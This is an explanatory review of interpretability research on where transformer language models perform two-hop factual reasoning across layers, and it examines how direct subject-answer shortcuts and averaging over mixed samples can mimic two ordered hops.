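# Shortcut confounds in studies that locate two-hop reasoning in transformer layers

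## What are the two hops, the layers and the shortcut?

Two-hop reasoning means answering a question by joining two facts. The question names the starting point of the first fact and asks for the end point of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can complete that sentence with "Yoko Ono" without first writing that John Lennon performed the song. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, want to know where the unwritten middle step happens.

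In the usual account, a model's early layers identify the intermediate person or thing, and its later layers use that result to reach the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes this staged process. This account fits the Imagine example only if the model gets to Yoko Ono through John Lennon. But a good deal of text mentions Imagine and Yoko Ono together, and a model trained on that text may have learned to get from one to the other directly.

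Some vocabulary will help. Imagine is the subject, John Lennon the bridge entity and Yoko Ono the answer. The first hop leads from the subject to the bridge entity, and the second hop from the bridge entity to the answer. If r1 stands for "performer of" and r2 for "spouse of", then r1(Imagine) = John Lennon and r2(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono, so that

answer = r2(r1(subject)).

A two-hop prompt names the subject and both relations but leaves out the bridge entity. The notation follows Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), which gives reasons to care how a model reaches its answer. If a model stores "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" as a separate item, correcting one of the two underlying facts will leave that item unchanged. Reasoning that leaves no written trace is also hard to monitor.

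### Hidden states and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. One pass over the prompt therefore produces a grid of hidden states, with one for each token at each layer. Llama 2 13B, one of the models in *Hopping Too Late*, has 40 layers, so the word "is" has 40 hidden states, and a reasoning step might occur at any of them.

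Every layer contains two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at each position as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output.

Attention computes a weighted mixture of information from several token positions, and it is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately. Since both sublayers add to the hidden state, what an early layer writes can persist to the last layer.

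Different layers play roughly different roles in recalling a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that MLPs in the middle layers did much of the recall at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the representation at this position, and that attention in higher layers then extracts the attribute needed to answer the prompt. This pattern is not a general rule for transformers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at that position than MLPs do.

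Information in the model moves only upward through the layers and forward through the text. Each layer receives only what the layers below it have produced, and a mask in the attention sublayer stops each position from using later tokens. The model predicts the next token from the top layer's hidden state at the last position.

In the Imagine prompt, the words "spouse" and "performer" come before the song title, so their hidden states can't contain any information about Imagine, however many layers the model has. The model could identify the performer as John Lennon only at the title or at the word "is" after it.

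### Two lookups in one pass

A composed route is a computation that forms the bridge entity internally and uses it to reach the answer. It needs two lookups in a fixed order, because the second takes the result of the first as its input. For this prompt, the second lookup can't retrieve John Lennon's spouse until some hidden state represents John Lennon.

Suppose that John Lennon first appears in layer 12 of a model, but the weights that connect him to Yoko Ono are in layers 5 to 10. Those layers have already run and cannot run again in the same pass. The model could complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly and still fail on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Writing down the intermediate step removes the difficulty, because the tokens "John Lennon" then enter at the bottom of the stack and pass through every layer. Otherwise, the second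 lookup can only use knowledge stored at or above the layer where the first one finished.

Researchers care about layer numbers because a model that composes must first represent the bridge entity, then do the second lookup in the same layer or a later one. They can look for that order inside the model. Biran and colleagues set out to do so, starting from the hypothesis that the model uses the same kind of knowledge extraction for both hops.

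### The direct route

They also acknowledge that a model might instead treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation between songs and people, and retrieve Yoko Ono without recalling John Lennon. Any computation that reaches the answer without using the bridge entity is a direct route. It needs only one lookup, and the bridge entity can appear anywhere or not at all.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two shortcuts that produce such answers. In a subject–answer shortcut, two names appear together so often in training text that the model produces the second when given the first, whatever the question asks. For example, a model might link "Imagine" directly to "Yoko Ono". In a relation–answer shortcut, the model ignores the subject and gives an answer that is common for the wording of the relation. A model would be using this shortcut if it completed "The spouse of the performer is"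 with "Yoko Ono" when no song had been named.

Their own example allows both shortcuts. The prompt is a sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and it stops after "the country of" for the model to complete. The composed route runs through the bridge entity, 1984, to the answer, the United States. But Johansson was also born in the United States, so plenty of text links her to the country for reasons unrelated to the Olympics, which creates a subject–answer shortcut. "The United States" is also a frequent continuation of "the country of", which creates a relation–answer shortcut.

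Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whatever method it uses, so neither shortcut is a malfunction.

### Reading a hidden state

Researchers look for the hops by reading hidden states or intervening on them. Reading can show that information is present at some point in the grid, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

The logit lens is the simplest reading method. A transformer's last step is to multiply its top hidden state by a matrix, which gives a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from a lower layer. If "Lennon" scores high in some layer's state at the word "Imagine", that state contains something the matrix can turn into Lennon's name. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, the method assumes that intermediate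 states have the same format as final ones. Often they do not, so the lens can miss a name that is present. If a name does show up, that is evidence only that the state contains it.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that has the model put a hidden state into words. The researcher runs the Imagine prompt and saves the state above "Imagine" at a chosen layer. The model then processes a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of unrelated things (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends with a placeholder "x". The researcher replaces the placeholder's state with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model describes John Lennon, the saved state counts as encoding him. This often works in early layers where the logit lens returns noise.

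Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers above the insertion point keep computing and can add information that the saved state did not hold. In a two-hop question, a state that contained only "the performer of Imagine" might become "John Lennon" during the inspection. Patchscopes therefore shows that the bridge entity can be recovered from a state with some further computation by the model. This is again evidence about whether the entity is present, and it is somewhat weaker than it first appears.

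### Interfering with the computation

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which is easy to apply to two-hop prompts. For example, a researcher can run "The spouse of the performer of Jolene is" and save the hidden states, then run the Imagine prompt with the state above "Imagine" replaced at one layer by the saved state from above "Jolene". If the output moves from Yoko Ono towards Carl Dean, Dolly Parton's husband, the model uses something in that state. The result doesn't show what it uses, because the patch transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that point, including the song, the singer and possibly the spouse.

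The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting a state from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting a spoiled state into a working run tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. A model with both a composed and a direct route to Yoko Ono could behave this way. An unchanged output after spoiling a state is therefore weak evidence that the state didn't encode the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere, but it may have been encoded in both places.

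Causal tracing is a variant that corrupts the run with random noise instead of a second prompt. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran it again with noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which damaged the prediction. In a third run, they kept the noise but reset one hidden state to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 above the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. This is evidence that the model uses that state, in the sense that restoring it is sufficient to recover part of the lost probability, though Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise.

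Attention knockout cuts a connection without directly editing the hidden states. The researcher sets the attention from one position to another to zero across a band of neighbouring layers. If blocking "is" from attending to "Imagine" destroys the answer, the model needed information that passed along that connection at those layers. Geva and colleagues developed the method on single facts, where blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. The method tests whether information is used, and specifically whether it is necessary, but it doesn't identify that information, which could be about John Lennon or Yoko Ono. Layers outside the band also remain open, so information may cross before or after the block.

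### Present but not used

Models can fail to use information that is present in their hidden states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at cases where a model gave a wrong answer. The study trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, to recover the right answer from the final layer. In one condition the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

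The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little. These results come from image models, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a related mismatch in language models. Removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

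For two-hop questions, there is a specific reason to expect hidden states to contain information the model doesn't use. Geva and colleagues found that the hidden state at a subject's last token accumulates many related words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's hidden state yielded "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". Similarly, John Lennon may become readable from the hidden states at "Imagine" because it is his song, whether or not the model then uses him to find a spouse.

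### Correct answers as a sample

Localisation studies, which try to find the layers and positions where a computation takes place, usually start from questions that the model answers correctly. Geva and colleagues restricted their analysis of single facts to correct predictions. Biran and colleagues first dropped questions that the model could still answer with the subject or the first relation removed. They analysed failures too, but their successful group contained only questions where the model completed both the two-hop prompt and the first hop correctly. They did not also require it to complete the second hop, "The spouse of John Lennon is", correctly.

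Selecting only correctly answered questions helps researchers study how the model succeeds, but the answer "Yoko Ono" is the same whichever route produced it. This selection may even favour shortcuts, because a direct link gives the model another way to answer correctly and so makes the question more likely to enter the sample. The layers reported for "the second hop" are then averages over questions, an unknown share of which may have involved no second hop.

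## What evidence places the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones?

In the sequential account, earlier layers resolve the first hop and later layers resolve the second. Most of the numbers supporting this account come from Biran and colleagues, who looked for both hops in six language models.

They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first picked the bridge entities with the most Wikidata statements within a fixed set of types. They then attached a fact on each side and used a template to turn each pair of facts into a sentence. The models were LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

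Filtering out shortcut questions left more than 70,000 questions per model, but the layer results come from much smaller samples. The correct group ranges from 172 questions (Pythia 12B) to 656 (LLaMA 3 70B), with at most 100 for each type of bridge entity. The failed group, in which the model knew both single facts but got the two-hop prompt wrong, has 202 to 595 questions per model.

### Where each entity becomes readable

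Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes at two positions, the last token of the subject ("Imagine") and the last token of the whole prompt ("is"). They inserted the hidden state from each layer into every layer of the second prompt in turn and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a state as encoding the entity if any continuation named it. In a 40-layer model, each state therefore had about 120 chances to be counted.

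The table shows their results for correctly answered questions. Each percentage is the share of questions for which the entity was readable at some layer, and each layer number is the first layer where it was readable, averaged over those questions.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity at end of subject | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
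| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The main support for the sequential account is that, in all six models, the bridge entity becomes readable at the end of the subject at an earlier layer than the answer does at the last token. The gap varies a good deal. It is about nine layers in LLaMA 2 13B but only 3.6 of 80 layers in LLaMA 3 70B, where the bridge entity becomes readable 34% of the way up the stack and the answer 38%.

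The averages cover only the questions in which Patchscopes found the entity, so the two columns describe different sets of questions. In LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity was readable at the subject in 49% of correct cases and the answer was readable at the last token in 71%, so both were readable in between 20% and 49% of correct cases. The averages do not show how often the bridge entity came before the answer within a single question.

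They also compare two different positions. At the last token alone, the answer is readable earlier on average than the bridge entity in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models. This doesn't refute the sequential account, because the bridge entity was already readable at the subject. But if the model carried John Lennon to the word "is" and only then looked up his spouse, we would expect the bridge entity to be readable there before the answer.

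Biran and colleagues did not look for the answer at the end of the subject, the song title. Both relations come before the title, so the model already has the information it needs there to work out Yoko Ono.

The correct groups may also include questions for which the model could not answer the second hop on its own. If a model cannot complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" but does complete the two-hop prompt with "Yoko Ono", it probably did not find that answer by looking up Lennon's spouse. Biran and colleagues don't report how many such questions the groups contain.

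The study also used a form of the logit lens to see which sublayers push the model towards the word it finally produces. In LLaMA 2 13B, that word was the top candidate in an MLP update at the last token in 68.5% of correct cases, first appearing at layer 33.1 on average. For attention updates, the share was 28.8%, and the average first layer was 32.0. The second hop in this model therefore seems to happen near layer 17 according to Patchscopes, but near layer 33 judging by when the sublayers promote the final word. Patchscopes may be detecting the answer long before the sublayers promote it, or the inserted state may be getting extra processing before Patchscopes produces the answer.

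### From the subject to the last token

If the model finds John Lennon at "Imagine" and Yoko Ono at "is", information has to move from the first position to the second. Biran and colleagues tested for this with attention knockout, blocking attention from the last token to the end of the subject across seven neighbouring layers. They also checked whether any update at the last token had the bridge entity as its top word, and whether they could decode that entity there with Patchscopes.

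At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 2 13B, the first detection came at layer 15.5 on average. In every model, the average fell between the layer where the bridge entity became readable at the subject and the layer where the answer became readable at the last token.

This fits the sequential account well, but the percentages pool all three methods, so they don't show how much of the support comes from the knockout. The knockout is the only intervention of the three, and a direct route would also need information from the subject.

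### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues proposed that some questions fail because the model "hops too late", finding the bridge entity only above the layers that hold the second fact. The layer averages support this weakly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable on average at layer 11.9 in failed cases and 8.9 in correct ones. It appeared later in failed cases in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

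Back-patching tests the idea more directly. It takes the hidden state from a later layer of a failed prompt, then reruns the prompt with that state inserted at an earlier layer in the same position. For example, if a representation of John Lennon first appeared at layer 20, inserting it at layer 8 would give the model another pass through layers 8 to 20, where it might retrieve his spouse.

Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and position. In LLaMA 2 13B, it repaired 32% at the end of the subject and 36% at the last token. The highest rate was in Pythia 6.9B, at the end of the subject.

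In these rates, a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs with the source above the target. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which patches will work. They also give no rate for the same number of patches with unrelated states, so it is hard to say how many repairs came from having so many attempts. Their finding that correct cases stayed at 100% has the same limitation, because it requires only one harmless pair per question.

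In *Hopping Too Late*, the best patches at the last token moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as one would expect if the model needed more layers for the second hop. A follow-up, *Auto-Patching* (2025), kept source and target five layers apart. Accuracy peaked when the source was around layers 10 to 12 and then declined. That makes a depth effect more plausible than the best-of-780 figure does on its own. Neither result shows what the extra layers do, and another pass might also help an incomplete direct lookup.

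### Testing the hops separately

Before their work on shortcuts, some of the same researchers tested the two hops separately. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts covering 52 question types. The analysis included prompts whether or not the model answered them correctly, so it avoids selecting for questions on which a shortcut succeeds.

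In their example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to something like "a plagiarist", and measured again. If the model identifies the singer, the original prompt should usually score higher, compared with half the time by chance.

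For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased this recall score. If x is the state and R(x) the score, the nudged state is

x + α∇R(x),

where ∇R(x) is the direction of steepest increase and α is the size of the nudge. They then checked whether a small nudge brought the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Again, chance is 50%, which they confirmed with a randomly initialised model.

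The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the subject | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is decent and strengthens with model size, while the evidence for the second is weaker and does not. In the 7B model, at most 46% of prompts passed both tests when the subject changed, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, about 45% would pass both (0.71 × 0.64), so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones as evidence that the two hops are connected. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from slightly different layers.

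The results behind these averages vary widely by question type. In the 70B model, 34 of the 52 types passed the first-hop test on more than 80% of prompts when the subject changed, and 38 did so when the relation changed. Only five types passed the second-hop test that often. Questions asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem did well on both tests. When the subject changed, their first-hop rates were 97%, 92% and 100% in the three models, and their second-hop rates were 84%, 89% and 82%. Yang and colleagues found that 12 types in the 70B model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts (0.8²) when the subject changed, and nine did so when the relation changed. A single layer number for "the second hop" therefore averages over types with good evidence of a second hop and types with almost none.

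The TwoHopFact results also do not show an early first hop. In LLaMA 2 7B, the first-hop signal was strongest at layer 31, the top layer, when the subject changed, and at layer 20 when the relation changed. The second-hop signal peaked at layer 30. This conflicts less with the Patchscopes results than it seems. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity from late states almost only when they inserted those states after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. They could also read it from early states, but by inserting those states elsewhere. The logit lens may therefore have failed to detect the bridge entity in the lower layers. Layer numbers from different reading methods are not directly comparable.

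*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024), a third study using the logit lens, does find the two hops in order, though in fairly late layers. It used 6,547 questions about the country where a celebrity was born, such as what its calling code is. In LLaMA 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, the scores of country names rose after the middle layers and then fell as the scores of possible answers rose, which is the order a composed route requires. From about two-thirds of the way up the layers, a linear model using the country scores explained, on average, more than half of the variation in the final answer scores. This evidence is correlational, as Shalev and colleagues acknowledge.

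### When the subject comes first

The position of each step depends on how the question is worded. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) reworded Biran and colleagues' questions to put the subject first, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Because "mother" now comes after the subject, the model can't identify Maria, Mozart's mother, as the bridge entity until it reaches that word.

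Logit flow is a method that scores individual neurons by how much they raise the log-probability of the model's prediction, then searches for MLP neurons in lower layers that activate the most important attention neurons. It was first applied to 889 questions that LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly in every form, both as single facts and as a two-hop prompt.

For single facts, they found that the model retrieves general features of an entity in layers 7 to 20. At "Mozart", these include information about both his mother and his father. In layers 20 to 31, at the relation word and the last token, the model combines these features with the relation to get Maria. For the second fact, it likewise retrieves Maria's features in layers 7 to 20 and selects her husband, Leopold, in layers 20 to 31.

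This fits poorly with a neat division into early and late hops. If the model needs layers 20 to 31 to identify Maria, it has already passed most of the layers that would retrieve her features. The layer ranges come from single-fact questions, so they show which layers each lookup normally uses, but the model may do the lookups differently when a question requires both.

Yu and colleagues then looked at LLaMA 2 7B's answers to 568 two-hop questions about people. The model gave the correct answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the rest, it skipped the first relation, as if asked for Mozart's spouse instead of the spouse of Mozart's mother. When it wrongly answered with the bridge entity, "Maria", the upper layers at the word "mother" had a stronger influence on the output. Information from that position reached the last token around layer 28, which left only layers 28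 to 31 to retrieve the correct answer, "Leopold". Those layers raised Leopold's score, but they raised Maria's more. Yu and colleagues consider this partly consistent with hopping too late, since the model still activates some of the second-hop knowledge.

Activation patching in LLaMA 2 7B gave the word "mother" only 1.66% of the importance in correct cases, compared with 5.43% in failed ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model mostly moves Mozart's features straight to the last token, where both relations are available. If so, the position where one would expect the model to complete the first hop contributes little to correct answers.

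Their proposed fix lets a lower layer attend to hidden states from higher ones. Adding this connection at layer 6, with some training, raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. For the Mozart question, the new connection drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother". These results suggest that limited depth is an obstacle, although the training may also have improved accuracy in other ways.

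### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since repeated parts of this work, all on open-weight models released in 2024 or earlier. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication. It used the same questions and Patchscopes prompt with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It kept only questions for which the model knew both single facts, which removes one of the problems with the original selection. This left 1,005 correctly answered questions for Llama and 241 for Qwen.

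In Llama, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 6.3 at the end of the subject and at layer 13.2 at the last token. The answer was first readable at layer 18.8. For Qwen, which has 28 layers, the figures were 4.3, 7.9 and 16.4. In both models, the bridge entity comes before the answer even at the last token, whereas Biran and colleagues found the opposite in the base version of Llama 3 8B. The stricter selection or instruction tuning might explain the difference.

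Yao and colleagues also swapped the bridge entity inside the model. For example, in a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. Such swaps succeeded 85% of the time in Llama and 97% in Qwen. This is good evidence that the later layers can do the second hop when they receive a bridge entity, but it doesn't establish whether the model had used France to reach the euro before the swap.

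In a different test, Yao and colleagues used questions that Llama could answer without the first relation, which look like shortcut cases. They edited the first fact, for example so that the Eiffel Tower would be in another country. The two-hop answer changed to match in about 65% of cases, so the model seems able to compose on some questions that look like shortcuts.

The failed cases in Yao and colleagues' study complicate the idea of hopping too late. On some questions, the model couldn't use the second fact in any two-hop prompt they tried. The bridge entity was readable at Llama's last token in only 17.7% of these cases, and not until layer 21.1 on average, which does look too late. On other questions, the model could use the second fact when the prompt had a different subject. In this group, the bridge entity was readable in 59.8% of cases, at layer 9.8 on average, but the answer was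 readable in only 22.7%. Back-patching worked better on this second group. Yao and colleagues attribute that to the patch strengthening a weak signal, which is a different explanation from a shortage of layers.

The order also holds on another question set, MQuAKE, designed to test edits to a model's knowledge. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) again required the model to know each individual fact. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity was first readable at the end of the subject at layer 4.4 in GPT-J and 4.6 in Llama 3 8B. The answer was readable at the last token at layers 8.4 and 10.1, respectively.

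Liu and colleagues also compared the bridge entity and the answer at the same position, which the original study had not done. At the end of the subject, the answer was readable at layer 3.8 in GPT-J and 5.2 in Llama, almost the same layers as the bridge entity. Patchscopes output from such low layers is noisy, and when they filtered it, entities further along the chain tended to appear in later layers. Still, much of the apparent distance between the hops comes from looking for the answer only at the last token. They found clearer departures from the sequential order in chains of three and four hops.

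In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on Biran and colleagues' questions, adapted to five languages. Both models have 80 layers. They looked for attention heads (the parallel units in an attention sublayer) that carry the bridge entity towards the answer, and found them clustered in layers 14 to 38 in Llama and 47 to 57 in Qwen. Disabling the heads shared across languages hurt two-hop answers 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads from the same layers.

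The heads clearly matter, but it's less clear that they carry the bridge entity. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to check only the language-specific heads, not the shared ones. They also found that a head's importance on two-hop prompts alone almost determined its ranking (a correlation of 0.96), and a head could be important on those prompts without having anything to do with a bridge entity such as John Lennon. If they are right about what the heads do, the transfer happens in the lower half of one model and in the upper half of another model with the same number of layers.

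*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced which components were important for 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, a relatively small model. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10, another cluster of MLPs appeared in layers 17 to 22, and both attention and MLPs were active in layers 29 to 35. This resembles a first hop in early layers followed by a second in later ones, but the importance scores do not show which entity each group of layers handles.

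Editing experiments provide better evidence about order. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted false facts into single MLP layers of GPT-J. For example, they might edit the model to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, then ask which country contains the world's tallest building. Ordinary training text would not teach the model to link "the tallest building" with Spain, so the new answer is unlikely to come from a subject–answer shortcut.

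When an edit inserted a false first-hop fact, two-hop accuracy fell from 28.3% for edits at layer 5 to 3.3% at layer 20. When it inserted a false second-hop fact, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.0%. The fall may have little to do with the order of the hops, because later edits worked less well in general. Accuracy on rephrased questions about the edited first-hop fact alone dropped from 92.5% to 31.7%. For second-hop edits, accuracy on rephrased questions also dropped, from 79.7% to 28.1%, yet two-hop accuracy rose. That rise is hard to explain unless the model sometimes looks up the second fact in later layers.

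The success rate was low, so this can be shown for only a minority of questions. He and colleagues raised it to 39.8% by copying the second-hop fact into six layers between 5 and 20. The improvement is consistent with different questions needing the fact at different depths. However, the copies also lowered accuracy on the unedited first hop to 50.1%, so the edited model may sometimes have produced the new answer without working through both facts.

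## How can a direct subject–answer link be mistaken for two ordered hops?

In most of the evidence for the sequential account, the bridge entity becomes readable at the subject in an early layer, and the answer becomes readable at the last token in a later layer. A model that went straight from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono could also produce this pattern, for several reasons that can all apply at once.

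### Averages over a mixture

Here is an invented example. A model answers 100 questions correctly. On 60 of them it composes, with the bridge entity becoming readable at layer 8 and the answer at layer 20. On the other 40 it takes a direct route, so the bridge entity never appears and the answer becomes readable at layer 12. A researcher averages over the questions where each entity was readable. The bridge entity comes out at layer 8, and the answer at layer

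0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8.

Composed answers appear at layer 20, while direct answers appear at layer 12 without a second hop. Averaging across all the questions could easily lead a study to report a first hop at layer 8 and a second at about layer 17, a pattern that no question in the sample shows.

The order of the averages is also weak evidence of how often the model composes. If p is the share of questions on which it composes, the answer's average is 12 + 8p. The bridge entity's average stays at 8 because it excludes questions where that entity never appeared. Even if the model composed on only 5 of 100 questions, the averages would be in the expected order, with 8 for the bridge entity and 12.4 for the answer.

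With real data, p can't be recovered from how often the bridge entity is readable (60% in the example), because the reading methods sometimes miss entities that are present. Biran and colleagues could not always read the answer at the last token, even when the model went on to produce it. When they failed to find the bridge entity at the subject, the model may have skipped it or Patchscopes may have missed it.

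Mixing direct and composed answers can also distort comparisons between correct and failed cases. The answer appeared later in failed cases in four of the six models, including LLaMA 3 8B, where it first became readable at layer 13.5 on average in correct cases and 17.2 in failed ones. Biran and colleagues interpret this delay as composition running late when it fails. The difference could also arise because the correct group contains more direct answers. If these arrive early, they lower the group's average even if composition takes place at the same depth in both groups. In the invented example, raising the composed share from 60% to 90% moves the answer's average layer from 16.8 to 19.2, with no change in how either route works.

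Averages can show the bridge entity appearing before the answer even when many individual questions don't follow that order. Checking questions one at a time avoids some of this problem. Liu and colleagues did so for 258 two-hop questions where both entities were readable in Llama 3 8B. On average, the bridge entity became readable at the subject well before the answer did at the last token, yet in 37.2% of the individual questions the answer became readable first. Patchscopes, the method used to read the entities, is noisy in low layers, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the model used a direct subject–answer link. Single-fact studies have the same problem. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) reproduced a well-known peak of activity at the subject from a pooled sample, although 67% of that sample did not support it.

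### Readable but unused

The example assumed that the bridge entity never appears when the model takes a direct route. This assumption favors the sequential account too much. Models retrieve a subject's attributes early, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment, and the bridge entity can be one of those attributes even when the model doesn't use it to reach the answer.

In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, so the hidden state at the subject can't depend on it. Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring tokens from that state and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the updates from early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%.

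In the Imagine prompt, both relations come before the title, so a model could use them to pick out the performer. But it could also retrieve John Lennon from the title without using the relations, along with Yoko Ono, the Beatles and the piano.

Enrichment can also produce the order of events expected from two hops. For 68.2% of the single-fact prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention update at the last token, usually in the upper layers, had the model's answer as its top word. When this extraction happened, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state. So even a single lookup has an early stage at the subject and a late stage at the last token. Suppose a model has stored "the spouse of the performer of" as one relation between songs and people. John Lennon could become readable at "Imagine" during the early stage, as one of many attributes, and Yoko Ono at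 the last token, "is", during the late stage. A researcher looking for the bridge entity at "Imagine" and the answer at "is" would find them in the expected order, even though the model did only one lookup.

If the bridge entity is often readable without being used, its readability should poorly predict whether the model answers correctly. This was the case in three of the six models that Biran and colleagues tested. The bridge entity was readable at the subject in 49% of correct cases and 48% of failed ones in LLaMA 2 13B, in 46% of both in LLaMA 3 8B, and in 75% and 78% in Pythia 6.9B. In the other three models, the rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher in correct cases. These results are consistent with two ordered hops, since a model may complete the first hop and then fail at the second. But they give little reason to treat a readable bridge entity as a sign that the model used it.

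A comparison of question types offers weak evidence to the contrary. In their work on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models are also much better at composing through countries than through years. In their survey, Pan and colleagues cite this result as showing that models construct the bridge entity when they reason and bypass it when they use shortcuts. However, the experiment compared countries with years, not composed answers with shortcut answers. One would also expect enrichment to retrieve a country for a person or a university, so the difference might have appeared even if the model never used the bridge entity.

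### Keeping the subject and changing the relation

We can test for enrichment directly by keeping the subject and changing the first relation. If John Lennon is readable only because the prompt mentions Imagine, he should be about as readable when the prompt asks about something other than the performer.

Yang and colleagues ran this control in their TwoHopFact study by replacing "the singer" of "Superstition" with phrases like "a plagiarist". If the subject alone drove enrichment, the original wording would favour the bridge entity half the time, but it did so in 63% of prompts in the smallest LLaMA 2 model and 76% in the largest. Their other comparison, which changed the song, can't distinguish the two explanations, because a different song also has different associations.

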